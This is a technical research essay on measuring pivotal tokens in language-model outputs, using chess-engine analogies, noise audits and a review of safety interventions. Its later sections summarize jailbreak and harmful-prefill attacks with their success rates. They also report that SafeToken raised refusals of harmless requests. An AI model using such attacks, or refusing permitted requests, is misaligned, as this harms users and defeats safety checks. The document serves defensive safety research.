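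The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after superhuman Go programs appeared in 2016 and 2017. Ordinary moves lost about 0.6 percentage points less than before, and moves that took a game into a new sequence lost about 1.1 points less. (A review article, *Computers and chess masters*, describes a separate study in which the improvement levelled off at about two points.) Gaining 0.6 points per move would add up to 18 points over a player's first 30 moves. Players did more than avoid rare disasters, because the yearly trend uses each player's median move, which a few blunders barely affect.

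Skill in chess also seems to affect results through many moves. Anderson and colleagues note that a player rated 1800 almost always beats one rated 1200, yet a player's rating is a weak predictor of whether any particular move will be a blunder. So one move can decide a game, but so can small advantages. None of these studies reports what share of a typical game's total loss comes from its few worst moves, which would answer the question more directly.

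### Best play and average play

Lichess tells its users that, from an engine's standpoint, "good moves don't exist". If a strong move is available, the position was already good before the player made it. The engine scores a position by its best move:

value before the move = the highest value after any available move.

Playing the engine's best move leaves the position's value for that player unchanged, and any other move either lowers it or leaves it the same. When White's chances rise during a game, the engine therefore counts the rise as a mistake by Black.

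The outcome probability before a token is an average over everything the model might write next, so a token can raise or lower it. Text generation has no opponent, so a rise in the chance of success comes from the model's own choice of token.

Real engines only approximate the rule that a move cannot gain value. Ismail calls an engine dynamically consistent if its evaluation stays the same before and after a move, and argues that this is practically impossible for an engine with limited computing power in a complex game. The engine searches a little further ahead once a move is played, which shifts its score. If the player is stronger than the grading engine, the measured losses can be negative. In nearly 159,000 computer games, Stockfish's average loss was −0.14 per game, which Ismail takes as a sign that it was stronger than the engines grading it.

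Game researchers can also measure average play, but they need a separate model of the player, and weakening an engine doesn't produce one. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that versions of Stockfish with limited search depth predicted 33% to 41% of human moves, and that the deepest searches did best even for weak players. Their neural network Maia, trained on human games, predicted up to 53%. A language model is easier to study in this respect because researchers can sample from the model itself.

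A full engine-style score would be useless for most text, however, because it would give every prefix the value of its best possible continuation. A model can nearly always write "wait", start again and reach the right answer, so almost every prefix would count as winning and hardly any token would count as a blunder. Most of the wrong solutions in which Ko and colleagues found a cliff could still have succeeded after it.

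### The blunder a model nearly always makes

A practical compromise is to apply the engine's rule to only one token and have the model write everything after it as usual. The best-alternative loss is then the chance of success after the best available token minus the chance after the token the model chose.

Suppose a model writes a bad token with probability 0.99, and then succeeds 10% of the time. With probability 0.01 it writes a different token, and then succeeds 90% of the time. The chance of success before the token is

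0.99 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 0.108.

When the model writes the bad token, the outcome curve falls from 0.108 to 0.10, a drop of only 0.008. The best-alternative loss is 0.90 − 0.10, or 0.80.

Any method that looks for drops in the curve would miss this token, because the 1 − q bound guarantees that the drop is small. More rollouts would only measure that drop more precisely. Given how the model usually continues, the prompt has in a sense already settled the outcome, so the curve would be low and nearly flat from the start. But changing a single token would raise the chance of success from about one in ten to nine in ten.

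The two measures differ by an amount that chess researchers already use. Notes on modeling chess players from the University at Buffalo define a player's expected loss in a position as the value of the best move minus the average value of the moves the player might choose, weighted by their probabilities. The same definition works for tokens. If m is the chance of success after the best token, p the chance before the token, and a the chance after the token chosen, then

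m − a = (m − p) + (p − a).

The term m − p, 0.792 in the example, is the expected loss from the model's habits at that point. The term p − a, 0.008 in the example, is the drop in the curve, which depends on the particular draw. Resampling along one trace measures only p − a.

Either baseline can be reasonable in a game. KataGo includes a model of how human players of different ranks move, and its documentation suggests an alternative way to judge a mistake, which is to take the score after the move, subtract the average score for players of that rank, and divide by the standard deviation. This would help a beginner find moves that were bad by a beginner's standards, but a mistake that nearly every beginner makes would score close to average and go unnoticed. In the example above, the bad token would score only a tenth of a standard deviation below average.

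The reasoning model R1-8B may make a habitual blunder of this kind at its first word. Forcing it to begin with "Safety" instead of its usual "Okay" or "Alright" made harmful answers much rarer, which implies an average best-alternative loss of at least 0.33. (For unsafe outputs, the best token is the one that leads to the lowest unsafe probability.)

The measure depends heavily on which tokens count as available. A chess position has a short list of legal moves, whereas a language model can in principle write any token in its vocabulary at any point. If "Sorry" is always allowed, nearly every token in a harmful response could show a large loss, because the model could have begun to refuse there instead. Restricting the search to likely tokens avoids this but can exclude the better token, as the 5% cut-off in Forking Paths Analysis would in the example. One solution is to test rarer tokens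 and report each one's probability next to its loss, to show whether the model could plausibly have written it.

Testing ten alternatives at each position also takes ten times as many rollouts as testing one, and picking the best of ten noisy estimates tends to exaggerate the loss.

| | Engine's loss | Drop in the outcome curve | Best-alternative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the choice with | The best move | The model's average token | The best available token |
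| Play assumed afterwards | Near-best play by both sides | The model's usual sampling | The model's usual sampling |
| Possible direction | Down or unchanged | Up or down | Down or unchanged |
| Detects habitual mistakes | Yes | No | Yes, if a better token is among those tested |
| Result for the 0.99 token | Not applicable | 0.008 | 0.80 |
| Common source of error | Too shallow a search | Too few rollouts | Too few rollouts or too few candidates |

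### Pitfalls that carry over to text

An engine can misjudge a move if it stops searching too soon. In a sample analysis in KataGo's documentation, the engine spent 495 of its 500 visits (search steps) on one move and only one or two on each of three others, so the differences between those three moves' scores mean little. A text experiment has the same weakness if it runs many rollouts from the chosen token and only a few from each alternative. Stopping each rollout early can also mislead. If a model usually corrects its mistake 200 tokens later, rollouts that end after 100 tokens will make the mistake look irreversible.

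More computation doesn't correct a flawed evaluator. Cerioli and colleagues warn that certain arrangements of stones can systematically mislead neural Go engines, and that using KataGo as the reference may favor engines with a similar design. A judge with the same blind spots as the language model it evaluates could likewise mark unsafe answers as safe, no matter how many rollouts it labels.

**Saturated scores.** Once a game is nearly decided, even a large loss of material barely changes the expected result. Similarly, if a response is already certain to count as unsafe, adding more dangerous detail can't raise its unsafe probability, though it would raise a severity score. That detail may still matter a great deal to anyone trying to limit the harm.

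Probabilities near zero cause the opposite problem. Under the Lichess formula, a loss of 300 centipawns always cuts the odds of winning to about a third, even where the percentage barely changes. Similarly, a token that raises the unsafe probability from 0.1% to 1% moves the curve by only 0.009 but multiplies the odds of an unsafe answer by about ten. Over a million responses that reach this point, that would mean about 9,000 more unsafe answers. For rare failures, the change in odds is therefore worth reporting alongside the change in probability.

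The threshold for a blunder is arbitrary, and different moves can qualify depending on whether it is 10 percentage points, three points of territory or a change in the result with best play. The number of pivotal tokens also depends on the threshold, as Ko and colleagues found with their cliffs, so a count is hard to interpret without the full distribution of changes.

**Hard positions that look like weak play.** Lichess warns that accuracy tends to fall in complex positions and can be high in one-sided games where most moves barely matter. Stockfish can evaluate a move's soundness but not how hard the move was to find. A model can similarly appear to have many pivotal tokens just because its outcomes on the prompts are uncertain. By the variance formula, the expected squared changes in success probability add up to 0.25 if a model succeeds half the time, and to less than 0.05 if it succeeds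 95% of the time. Comparing two models fairly requires either prompts on which they have similar success rates or a measure that divides the squared changes by this total.

Extra thinking can also be a sign of difficulty. Anderson and colleagues found that players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, even in the same position, probably because they were unsure what to do. Similarly, if long reasoning traces fail more often than short ones, their length isn't necessarily the cause.

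Flagging only large drops can put the blame on the last error even when earlier, smaller errors did more damage. Suppose a chess player's evaluation falls from 0 to −300 centipawns in six steps of 50, then to −600 in one move. On the Lichess curve, each small step lowers the player's winning chances by less than five points, so none is a blunder by the 10-point rule. Software would flag only the final move, which lowers them by 15 points, although the six small steps together lowered them by 25.

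The last large drop in a trace can mislead in the same way, and so can Lin and colleagues' critical tokens, which usually come after most of the chance of success is gone. Comparing the change at the flagged token with the total change before it shows how much of the decline that token accounts for.

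## How many apparent pivotal tokens are noise

An outcome curve estimated from a few dozen rollouts per position looks jagged even where the true probability never changes. Suppose the true probability is 0.5 at every token, and a researcher marks every change of at least 0.2 between neighboring estimates, the cut-off in the Phi-4 illustration. Chance alone would produce these results:

| Rollouts per position | Chance of a false change at each token | False changes in 300 tokens |
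|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 151 |
| 30 | 16% | 47 |
| 64 | 2.7% | 8 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 1.7 |
| 200 | 0.008% | 0.02 |

Estimates vary less when the true probability is near 0 or 1. With 64 rollouts, a false change is about a hundred times rarer at a true probability of 0.9 than at 0.5.

### Curves with hundreds of rollouts

*Forking Fast* (Bigelow et al.) drew 1,000 rollouts at every token for two questions. The curves became smooth almost everywhere, with sudden changes only at a few forks. The paper then split the rollouts into separate groups of equal size and measured how much the curves from different groups disagreed. If the disagreement comes only from sampling, it should shrink as one over the square root of the group size, which gives a slope of −0.5 on log-log axes. The fitted slope was −0.49, and the disagreement was within 2% of the theoretical value for independent draws. Slopes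 for the full set of 100 questions were slightly shallower, between −0.46 and −0.48.

Most of the jaggedness in a curve estimated from few samples therefore comes from the sampling and isn't evidence that the model is sensitive to every word. For the same reason, anyone can calculate the rate of false changes in advance, as in the table above.

Only 35 questions had a fork of at least 0.15, and 21 had one of at least 0.20. Smoothing had already stopped helping at forks of 0.15, probably because a break placed one token too early or too late pools rollouts from the wrong side of the fork. Some of the smaller forks may be noise. Even with 200 rollouts per position, a curve that is actually flat at 0.5 will show a change of 0.10 or more by chance at about 5% of tokens.

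The smoothed curves also need better error bars, because intervals meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so only 48% to 64% of the time. Software can add false forks too. Bigelow and colleagues found that a popular library for detecting breaks could silently replace the user's formula with its default, which changed the number of breaks it detected.

Both models had 8 billion parameters, the questions were multiple-choice, and continuations stopped at 400 tokens for one model and 1,536 for the other. The square-root rule should hold for any independent rollouts with a consistent judge, but it is an open question whether forks are equally sparse in long, free-form answers to harmful requests.

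### An audit of the cliff tokens

Ko and colleagues' test for cliff tokens is stricter than a fixed cut-off of 0.2. At a true probability of 0.5, the difference between two estimates has a standard error of 0.088, and the threshold is about 0.245, or 2.8 standard errors. If the true probability does not change, the difference exceeds this threshold at about 0.27% of tokens, or 0.8 false cliffs in 300 tokens. At a true probability of 0.9 or 0.1, the test produces closer to 0.05 false cliffs in 300 tokens. The number of false cliffs therefore depends on how long the true probability stays near 0.5.

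Near-certain tokens give a more direct estimate of how many cliffs are false. The 1 − q bound rules out a real cliff at these tokens if the rollouts use the same sampling settings as the trace. Ko and colleagues used the same settings for both, so their 207 "deterministic" cliffs, 29% of all 709 cliffs, should be false.

The same noise must also produce some false cliffs at other tokens. For Qwen3-8B, 69.1% of all tokens were near-certain, and 46 cliffs fell on them. If noise affects every kind of token equally, the model should have about 67 false cliffs in total (46/0.691). Repeating this for each model gives about 290 false cliffs, or 41% of all detections. Ko and colleagues do not make this estimate. It is calculated from their published figures, as are the averages in the last column below.

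| Model | Cliffs | Deterministic cliffs | Estimated false cliffs | Average drop in new rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 46 | 67 (69%) | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72 | 32 | 43 (60%) | 0.10 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 84 | 38 | 49 (58%) | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 124 | 37 | 58 (46%) | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 127 | 28 | 42 (33%) | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95 | 16 | 22 (23%) | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 111 | 10 | 13 (12%) | 0.26 |
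| All | 709 | 207 | 294 (41%) | 0.19 |

The last column comes from the deletion test on all 358 traces with a cliff. It is an independent check, because the estimate of false cliffs did not use the new rollouts from this test. The three Llama models have the lowest estimated shares of false cliffs and the largest drops in the new rollouts, while Qwen3-8B has the highest share and the smallest drop.

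The sizes of the drops are also consistent with this estimate. If 69% of Qwen3-8B's cliffs were false, the real ones would need an average drop of about 0.26 to produce the measured average of 0.08. Across the seven models, the required average ranges from 0.24 to 0.40, which is plausible for real cliffs. The match is approximate because the deletion test covered only first cliffs, while the estimate covers all of them.

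Correcting for noise also removes the apparent trend towards fewer sampled-off cliffs in larger models. After subtracting the estimated false cliffs, the sampled-off share is 51% for Qwen3-8B, 45% for Qwen3-4B and 50% for Qwen3-0.6B. For the Llama models it is 76%, 70% and 70%, from largest to smallest. The trend probably appeared only because more of the larger models' cliffs were false.

### What could make the estimate wrong

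The weakest assumption is that noise affects all kinds of token equally. If near-certain tokens are more common where the chance of success is close to 0 or 1, noise produces fewer false cliffs at them than elsewhere, and 41% is too low; it is too high if they are more common in the middle of that range. The estimate also counts only cliffs where the true curve is flat. A token with a real drop of 0.10 passes the test about 5% of the time, and its measured drop is then more than twice the real one.

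Re-tokenization could also make some deterministic cliffs reproducible. The bound applies only if each rollout continues from exactly the tokens in the trace. If the software converts the prefix to text and then tokenizes it again, two tokens such as "7" and "7" could become a single "77". The model would then continue from a prefix it had not written, and its chance of success could really be lower. New rollouts at only the 207 deterministic cliffs would test for this, because drops caused by re-tokenization would persist, unlike those caused by sampling noise.

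Feeding in identical tokens does not always return a model to exactly the same state. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (Matteson, 2026) compared three ways of measuring how much a token affects the answer to a grade-school math problem. The first continued from the internal state that the model had saved while writing. The second repeated the first with the same random seeds, and the third fed the tokens in again as a new prompt. The third method gives slightly different probabilities because rounding in the processor depends on how the software groups its calculations.

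In most of the tests, the estimates used 4 to 16 continuations. Two identical runs disagreed on whether a token's effect was positive, negative or zero in 9% to 23% of the cases that counted. Feeding the tokens in again raised the disagreement by 14 to 28 percentage points. Most of these changes were between zero and a small effect, and reversals of sign were rare. But the choice of "critical" tokens changed a lot. When Matteson selected tokens with an effect of at least 0.5, the overlap between selections (the number of tokens in both divided by the number in either) was 63% to 96% for two identical runs and 34% to 90% for the original run and the one after re-feeding. Software that always does its calculations in the same order removed all the disagreement.

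Rounding errors probably do not explain the deterministic cliffs. They showed no clear tendency to raise or lower the estimates, so they act more like a new set of random draws than a real drop. Bigelow and colleagues also found almost the same variation between separate runs as within one run (0.0451 and 0.0442 on their distance measure), which suggests that rounding added little extra noise. Matteson's results apply to positions where the model's top two choices were close, and they matter most for studies that use only a few rollouts.

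Ko and colleagues also trained models to avoid cliff tokens, and training on deterministic cliffs helped less than training on the other types. This could be because some deterministic cliffs are false, so there is nothing useful to learn from them. It could also be because a token with 99% probability is hard to train away. Training changed the probability of these tokens by at most 0.06 percentage points, compared with up to 5 points for the uncertain cliffs.

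### Drops that disappear within four tokens

When Ko and colleagues compared estimates only at the ends of four-token chunks, they found 40.7% of the cliffs. They attribute the missed cliffs partly to real recoveries within a chunk, but noise can produce the same pattern. On a flat curve at 0.5, a false cliff typically appears when one estimate is about 0.12 too high and the next is about 0.12 too low. The estimate after that is unlikely to be as low, so the curve seems to recover.

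The results for longer chunks fit noise better than real recoveries. If real recoveries were the main cause, chunks of 32 tokens should miss many more cliffs than chunks of four, because the model would have more time to recover. Recall fell only from 40.7% with four-token chunks to 34.5% with 32-token chunks. Most of the loss was already present at four tokens, as expected if many of the drops lasted for a single estimate.

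The averaging identity supports the same conclusion. After a real drop in an on-policy trace, the true curve stays at its new level on average, though some traces recover and others fall further. After a false drop, the estimated curve tends to rise.

Noise may not explain all the cliffs that chunks miss. If 41% of the cliffs are false and chunks miss nearly all of those, recall would be about 59% even if chunks detected every real cliff. The observed recall is 18 points lower, which could be due to real recoveries or to real drops close to the threshold. A four-token chunk never compares the same two estimates that revealed the cliff, so a drop that barely passed the threshold in the first comparison may well miss it in the second.

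The released rollout data would allow a test of whether the cliffs are noise that takes little compute. For each cliff, one can compare the estimate one position before the pair that flagged it with the estimate one position after that pair. The average gap between these two estimates should remain large if the drops are real and lasting, and should be close to zero if they are noise.

### Testing hundreds of tokens at once

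A test with a 5% false positive rate will usually flag some tokens by chance when applied to hundreds of them. *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026), for example, tested 200 tokens on which a small model still disagreed with a larger one after being trained to imitate it. For each one, the study banned the small model from ever writing that token and measured the change in accuracy on two benchmarks.

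Seven tokens looked important on the mathematics benchmark and three on the instruction-following benchmark. With 200 tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about ten positive results on each benchmark. None of the tokens that looked important passed the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, or a more lenient correction, even when it tolerated 20% false discoveries.

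All ten bans lowered accuracy, and the study treats this as evidence that some of the tokens matter, because ten results in the same direction would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.002). But that calculation assumes the ten results are independent. On each benchmark, every ban is compared with the same baseline score, so a baseline that was high by chance would make many bans look harmful.

For a trace of 300 tokens, the Bonferroni correction requires a chance of error below 0.00017 at each token. With 64 rollouts on each side and a true probability near 0.5, a drop must be at least about 0.32 to meet this standard. Raising the cliff test's base value from 0.1 to 0.2, which left 202 cliffs, brings the test close to it. A flat curve at 0.5 would then pass about forty times less often, so by the earlier estimate only about seven of the 202 cliffs would be false.

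After the correction, nearly 200 large drops remain in 1,610 solutions, or about one for every eight solutions. The looser setting leaves about 415, or one for every four. Noise therefore accounts for a large share of the reported drops, but hundreds of them are probably real.

### Regression to the mean

A real drop also looks larger than it is if the researcher picked it out for its size. Suppose the true chance of success falls by 0.15, from 0.575 to 0.425. With 64 rollouts on each side, the cliff test flags this token about 15% of the time, and only when sampling error exaggerates the drop. In those cases the measured drop averages 0.29, nearly double the true one. A second measurement would tend to be closer to 0.15, an effect called regression to the mean.

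The same problem affects other choices based on noisy scores. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes it in public rankings of language models, where the top-scoring model tends to be lucky as well as good. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured the effect in systems that propose rewrites, test them and keep the best one. With 16 test items, the winner kept only 1% to 51% of its advantage when tested on new items. Shrinking the winners' scores by an estimate of this loss reduced the average error from 5.0 points to at most 0.6. A similar correction could give a better estimate of the average size of pivotal tokens, but it would not show which individual tokens are real.

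New rollouts can show whether an apparent pivotal token is noise, and testing a single candidate takes little compute. If the candidate is halfway through a 500-token trace, drawing 400 new rollouts from just before it and 400 from just after it takes about 200,000 tokens, compared with 8 million for the original scan. The final estimate must use only the new rollouts, because combining them with the old ones would keep part of the original exaggeration.

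Selecting traces by outcome can distort even the new estimate. A trace that really loses most of its chance of success seldom ends correctly, so a larger share of the cliffs in correct traces are false. This helps explain why the average drop in the deletion test was only about half as large for correct traces as for wrong ones. The average of 0.19 for all 358 traces is not affected by this selection.

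### Traces that a researcher chose because they ended badly

Bachmann and colleagues prove that among traces that end correctly, the expected chance of success never falls from one token to the next. The same proof applies to the probability of an unsafe output in traces that end unsafe, so a rise in that probability is evidence of pivotal tokens only if it is concentrated at a few tokens.

Even a concentrated rise needs care when the outcome is rare. Suppose an unsafe response requires seven fair coin tosses to come up heads, so that it happens once in 128 runs. In every unsafe trace, the unsafe probability doubles at each toss:

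0.8%, 1.6%, 3.1%, 6.3%, 12.5%, 25%, 50%, 100%.

All seven tosses were necessary for the unsafe response and equally likely to stop it, but a search with a cut-off of 0.2 marks only the last two as pivotal. The share of variance also favours later tosses, with half of it in the final one. The seven steps are equal on a logarithmic scale, so a late jump on the ordinary scale doesn't show that the decision came late.

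### When the judge is wrong

More rollouts reduce sampling noise, but they don't correct a judge that mislabels responses. Even if the judge's error rates are constant, they shrink every jump in the curve. If the judge flags 90% of the unsafe responses (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the safe ones (its specificity), jumps shrink to 85% of their true size. A true rise from 0.30 to 0.60 appears as a rise from 0.305 to 0.56. A true change of 0.20 appears as 0.17, which is below the smallest change the cliff test can detect.

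Dividing the measured change by 0.85 corrects its average size but also enlarges the sampling error. The researcher also needs human labels to estimate the two error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with error rates of 10% and 30%, in which about 200 labeled responses were needed to estimate an overall rate to within about 0.05.

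Sampling new rollouts cannot reveal a false jump caused by a change in the judge's accuracy along the trace. Suppose the true unsafe probability stays at 0.20 and the judge catches 90% of unsafe responses throughout. If it wrongly flags 5% of safe responses before some token and 25% after it, the measured probability rises from 0.22 to 0.38 with each new set of rollouts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) studies this kind of bias in comparisons and reports that corrections become unstable with few human labels.

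Such shifts are plausible because the wording of a response often changes after the token under study. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges gave different verdicts on paraphrased or translated versions of the same response. The judges recognized explicit harm, such as violence, better than unsafe advice in regulated fields, such as finance.

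Judges agree with people fairly well in some validation studies. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two language models and three people rated 80 examples for severity on a five-point scale. For final responses, the models gave exactly the same score as a person 86.7% of the time, slightly more often than two people agreed with each other (84.3%). Agreement on the reasoning was 84.7%.

High agreement can hide disagreement about the rare unsafe cases. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), judges from two companies agreed on 95.2% of 250 responses. One judge flagged 21 as unsafe and the other flagged 19, so they must have agreed on only 14 of the 26 that at least one flagged. Most of the agreement was on clearly safe responses. The main judge did agree well with human labels (kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

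Attacks designed to get around safety training make judging much harder. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automated judges with 6,642 human labels on responses from four models. Averaged over the attacks, models and topics, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The sample included only responses that a fifth judge had marked as harmful, which left out most of the easy refusals. The result therefore applies to difficult cases, and the judges would be more accurate over all responses.

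Those difficult cases still matter for research on pivotal tokens because researchers often search many samples for a few unsafe traces. If 1% of responses are truly unsafe and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, about 85% of the responses it flags are safe. Someone who draws outcome curves for those traces would mostly be studying the judge's mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the same problem for attacks that generate up to 10,000 responses and keep the one that looks most harmful, since more attempts create more chances for a false alarm.

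### A protocol for a credible claim

1. Choose the model, sampling settings, judge and minimum size of change before looking at any curve. Keep every sampled trace, or state how the selection worked. If the study starts from unsafe traces, have a person confirm that they are unsafe.
2. Continue each rollout from the exact tokens of the trace, with the same sampling settings. Repeat one batch to see how much the results vary, and use software with a fixed order of calculation if it is available.
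3. Scan the trace, and report how many changes of the chosen size a flat curve would show with the same number of rollouts. Include some near-certain tokens as a control, because any large change there points to noise or a software error.
4. Draw several hundred new rollouts on each side of every candidate, and report the size of the change from these alone, with a margin of error that allows for the number of candidates.
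5. Have people label a sample of responses from both sides of the token without knowing which side each came from. Check that the judge makes the same kinds of error on both.
6. Report the token's probability and its share of the total change in the trace. For rare outcomes, include the change in odds.

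## Whether changing a few tokens prevents the unsafe output

If a few tokens decide whether an output is unsafe, changing those tokens should often prevent the unsafe output. Researchers have tried training models to prefer other tokens, inserting text at the start of the reasoning, and stopping or resampling risky text as the model writes. Several of these methods prevent most harmful answers. But an intervention can work without changing whatever originally decided the outcome, so success alone does not show whether a few tokens decided it.

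### Training on single tokens

Abdin and colleagues trained Phi-4 on the pairs from Pivotal Token Search with direct preference optimization (DPO). Call the preferred token in a pair w and the rejected one l. Let π be the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy from before training. The loss for one pair is

−log σ(β log [π(w)/π₀(w)] − β log [π(l)/π₀(l)]),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and β is a constant that controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training raises w from 0.2 to 0.3 and lowers l from 0.5 to 0.4, the loss falls to 0.43.

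Training on about 250,000 such pairs raised Phi-4's score on competition mathematics from 77.1% to 80.5%, and on graduate-level science questions from 47.3% to 53.6%. DPO on whole responses, without the pivotal pairs, reached 77.6% and 52.4%. The report gives no result for pairs from arbitrary positions, so the gain may not depend on the tokens being pivotal. Only 3,000 of the pairs came from a category that included safety.

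Ko and colleagues used the same loss in Cliff-DPO. They looked for cliffs in solutions to 7,473 grade-school problems and tested the ten likeliest tokens at each one with 64 rollouts. They then paired the cliff token with every alternative that did not cause a cliff. Training on each type of cliff separately gave these scores on GSM1K:

| Model | Before training | Deterministic | Uncertain | Sampled-off |
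|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.2% | 78.1% | 79.6% | 78.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 36.0% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 57.0% | 57.3% | 62.0% | 62.9% |

Deterministic cliffs, where the model was almost certain of the token, also helped least on the other two benchmarks. There were fewer pairs of this type, but adding them to the other two types didn't consistently improve results either.

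The loss depends on ratios of probabilities, so it can fall a lot without changing what the model writes. This helps explain why training barely changed the probability of these tokens. Suppose the rejected token has a probability of 0.999 and the preferred one 0.0005. Doubling the preferred token's probability to 0.001 lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.41 (with β at 1), but the model still writes the rejected token more than 99.8% of the time.

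Training on a few tokens can be efficient. Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.6% on GSM1K after training on about 21,000 tokens from the uncertain cliffs, and 78.4% after ordinary DPO on nearly 2 million tokens from whole solutions.

But avoiding cliffs explains little of the gain. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 32 uncertain cliffs in its 230 test solutions and gave them an average probability of 56%, so it reached roughly 57 points where it could have written one, or about one in every four solutions. Training on uncertain cliffs lowered the average probability of these tokens by 1.6 percentage points. Even if a solution always failed with the cliff and always succeeded without it, that drop would add only about 0.4 points to accuracy. Accuracy on the three benchmarks rose by 1.4 to 2.7 points, so most of the improvement probably came from broader changes in how the model writes.

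### One learned token at the start

Yang and colleagues traced unsafe answers to the first token of the reasoning and built SafeToken to intervene at that position. SafeToken is an artificial token inserted between every prompt and the model's response. Like any token, it has an embedding, the list of numbers that represents it in the network. For R1-8B, this list has 4,096 numbers. They start out as the embedding of the word "Safety", and training on 1,000 examples adjusts them while leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

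Harmful answers to the StrongREJECT requests fell from 37.3% to 2.2% for R1-8B and from 49.2% to 4.8% for R1-7B. But refusals of harmless requests on XSTest rose from 5.2% to 11.6% for R1-8B and from 13.2% to 37.2% for R1-7B. R1-8B's score on general knowledge questions also fell, from 69.9% to 66.0%.

The token worked less well against jailbreaks. On the WildJailbreak prompts, it reduced R1-8B's harmful answers from 50.8% to 23.2%, while STAR-1, which trains all 8 billion of the model's parameters, reduced them to 7.8%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a jailbreak changes how the model assesses the request while reading it, before SafeToken can have any effect. If so, the prompt may have largely determined the outcome in these cases.

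When Yang and colleagues trained a token to go before the prompt instead of after it, 41.9% of R1-8B's answers and 64.9% of R1-7B's were harmful, more than with no token at all. This shows that the end of the prompt is a much better place for the token than the beginning. The comparison did not include later positions in the response, so it doesn't show that the opening of the response is better than those.

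SafeToken, like the usual "Okay", is the same on every run, so it acts like part of the prompt and cannot explain differences between runs. The model also could never have sampled SafeToken, because no word has its embedding.

### Restoring refusal later in the text

If safety training mostly affects the opening tokens, one remedy is to train the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues did this for Llama-2-7B-Chat with 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training examples the refusal came immediately, and in the other half it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, often mid-sentence. They also included ordinary requests, paired with the model's original answers, to preserve its usefulness.

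After this training, forcing the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer led to harmful output 4.5% of the time, down from 57.0%. The success rate of an attack that repeatedly samples responses under different temperatures and other settings also fell, from 54.9% to 11.3%. That attack is closer to ordinary use, because the model writes the whole response itself. The model did slightly worse on ordinary requests, where its answers beat a reference model's 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

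Qi and colleagues' training protects less well later in a response. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) started models' responses with up to 2,500 tokens of harmful text, written by a GPT model they had trained to misbehave. After 500 tokens, a version of Gemma-2-9B with Qi and colleagues' training refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases, depending on the set of requests. The ordinary version refused in at most 1.3% of cases.

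Their own method uses the header, a short string of tokens that marks the start of the model's turn in a conversation. Safety training teaches a model to refuse immediately after this header, so about every 100 tokens they copy the response so far, add the header again, and have the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the response ends. Otherwise the system discards the copy and the response continues. After 500 harmful tokens, this stopped Gemma in 79% to 94% of cases. A second version does not generate the extra tokens. It applies a simple classifier to the model's internal state at the inserted header, which raised the rate to at least 99.7%.

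These results show that a model can still refuse deep into a harmful answer, but not that the outcome was still undecided at that point. Without the header, Gemma almost never refused after 500 harmful tokens, so the unsafe probability was close to 1 and the model's own next few tokens could hardly change it. Inserting the header reversed an outcome that was already nearly certain. The classifier version is even weaker evidence of what decided the outcome, since it ends the response without changing what the model would have written.

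### Acting only when the risk is high

Changing every response affects many that would have been safe anyway. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, try to avoid this by using an estimate of the outcome curve while the model writes. Let V be the probability that the finished response will be safe, which is 1 minus the unsafe probability. The system draws a token, estimates V with that token included, and keeps the token if V is at least a threshold c. Otherwise it draws others, and if none passes, it uses the one with the highest V.

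The threshold limits how often the filter changes a response that would have been safe. Consider only responses that end safe. Among these, tokens that lead to a value V′ are over-represented by a factor of V′/V. The average odds of an unsafe ending after the token, (1 − V′)/V′, are therefore the ordinary average of (1 − V′)/V. By the averaging identity, this equals (1 − V)/V, the odds before the token. So in this group the odds stay level on average, and since they are never negative, they can seldom grow large. If p is the chance of a safe response at the prompt, the share of safe responses in which V ever falls below c is at most

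[c/(1 − c)] × [(1 − p)/p].

With p = 0.9 and c = 0.5, the limit is 11%.

The limit holds only for the true V. Einbinder and colleagues estimate V with a small network that reads the model's internal state, and choose c by testing it on safe responses set aside for the purpose. They can then set a target for the share of safe responses that the filter changes, and the measured share closely followed this target. One experiment gave these results:

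| Set of requests | Unsafe without the filter | Unsafe with the filter | Target share of safe responses changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 16% | 6.5% | 45% |
| BeaverTails | 14% | 7.5% | 65% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 24% | 6.5% | 85% |

For every 100 HH-RLHF requests, the filter would change about 38 safe responses to prevent 9 or 10 unsafe ones. That is many for a method meant to leave safe text alone, although a change can be as small as one redrawn token. Stricter targets change fewer responses but prevent less harm. Responses were about as helpful as those from competing methods, or more helpful, and those that were already safe did not become noticeably less helpful. But the same Llama model labeled the training data and graded the results, so the filter may have learned that model's mistakes.

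With the true V, the filter would work equally well whether a few tokens or many small steps decided the outcome. If V is at least c before a token, the averaging identity guarantees that some next token keeps V at c or higher. V is 0 or 1 at the end of the text, so it must be 1 if every token passed the filter. The filter would therefore prevent every unsafe response, provided that V starts at c or higher and the filter always finds a passing token.

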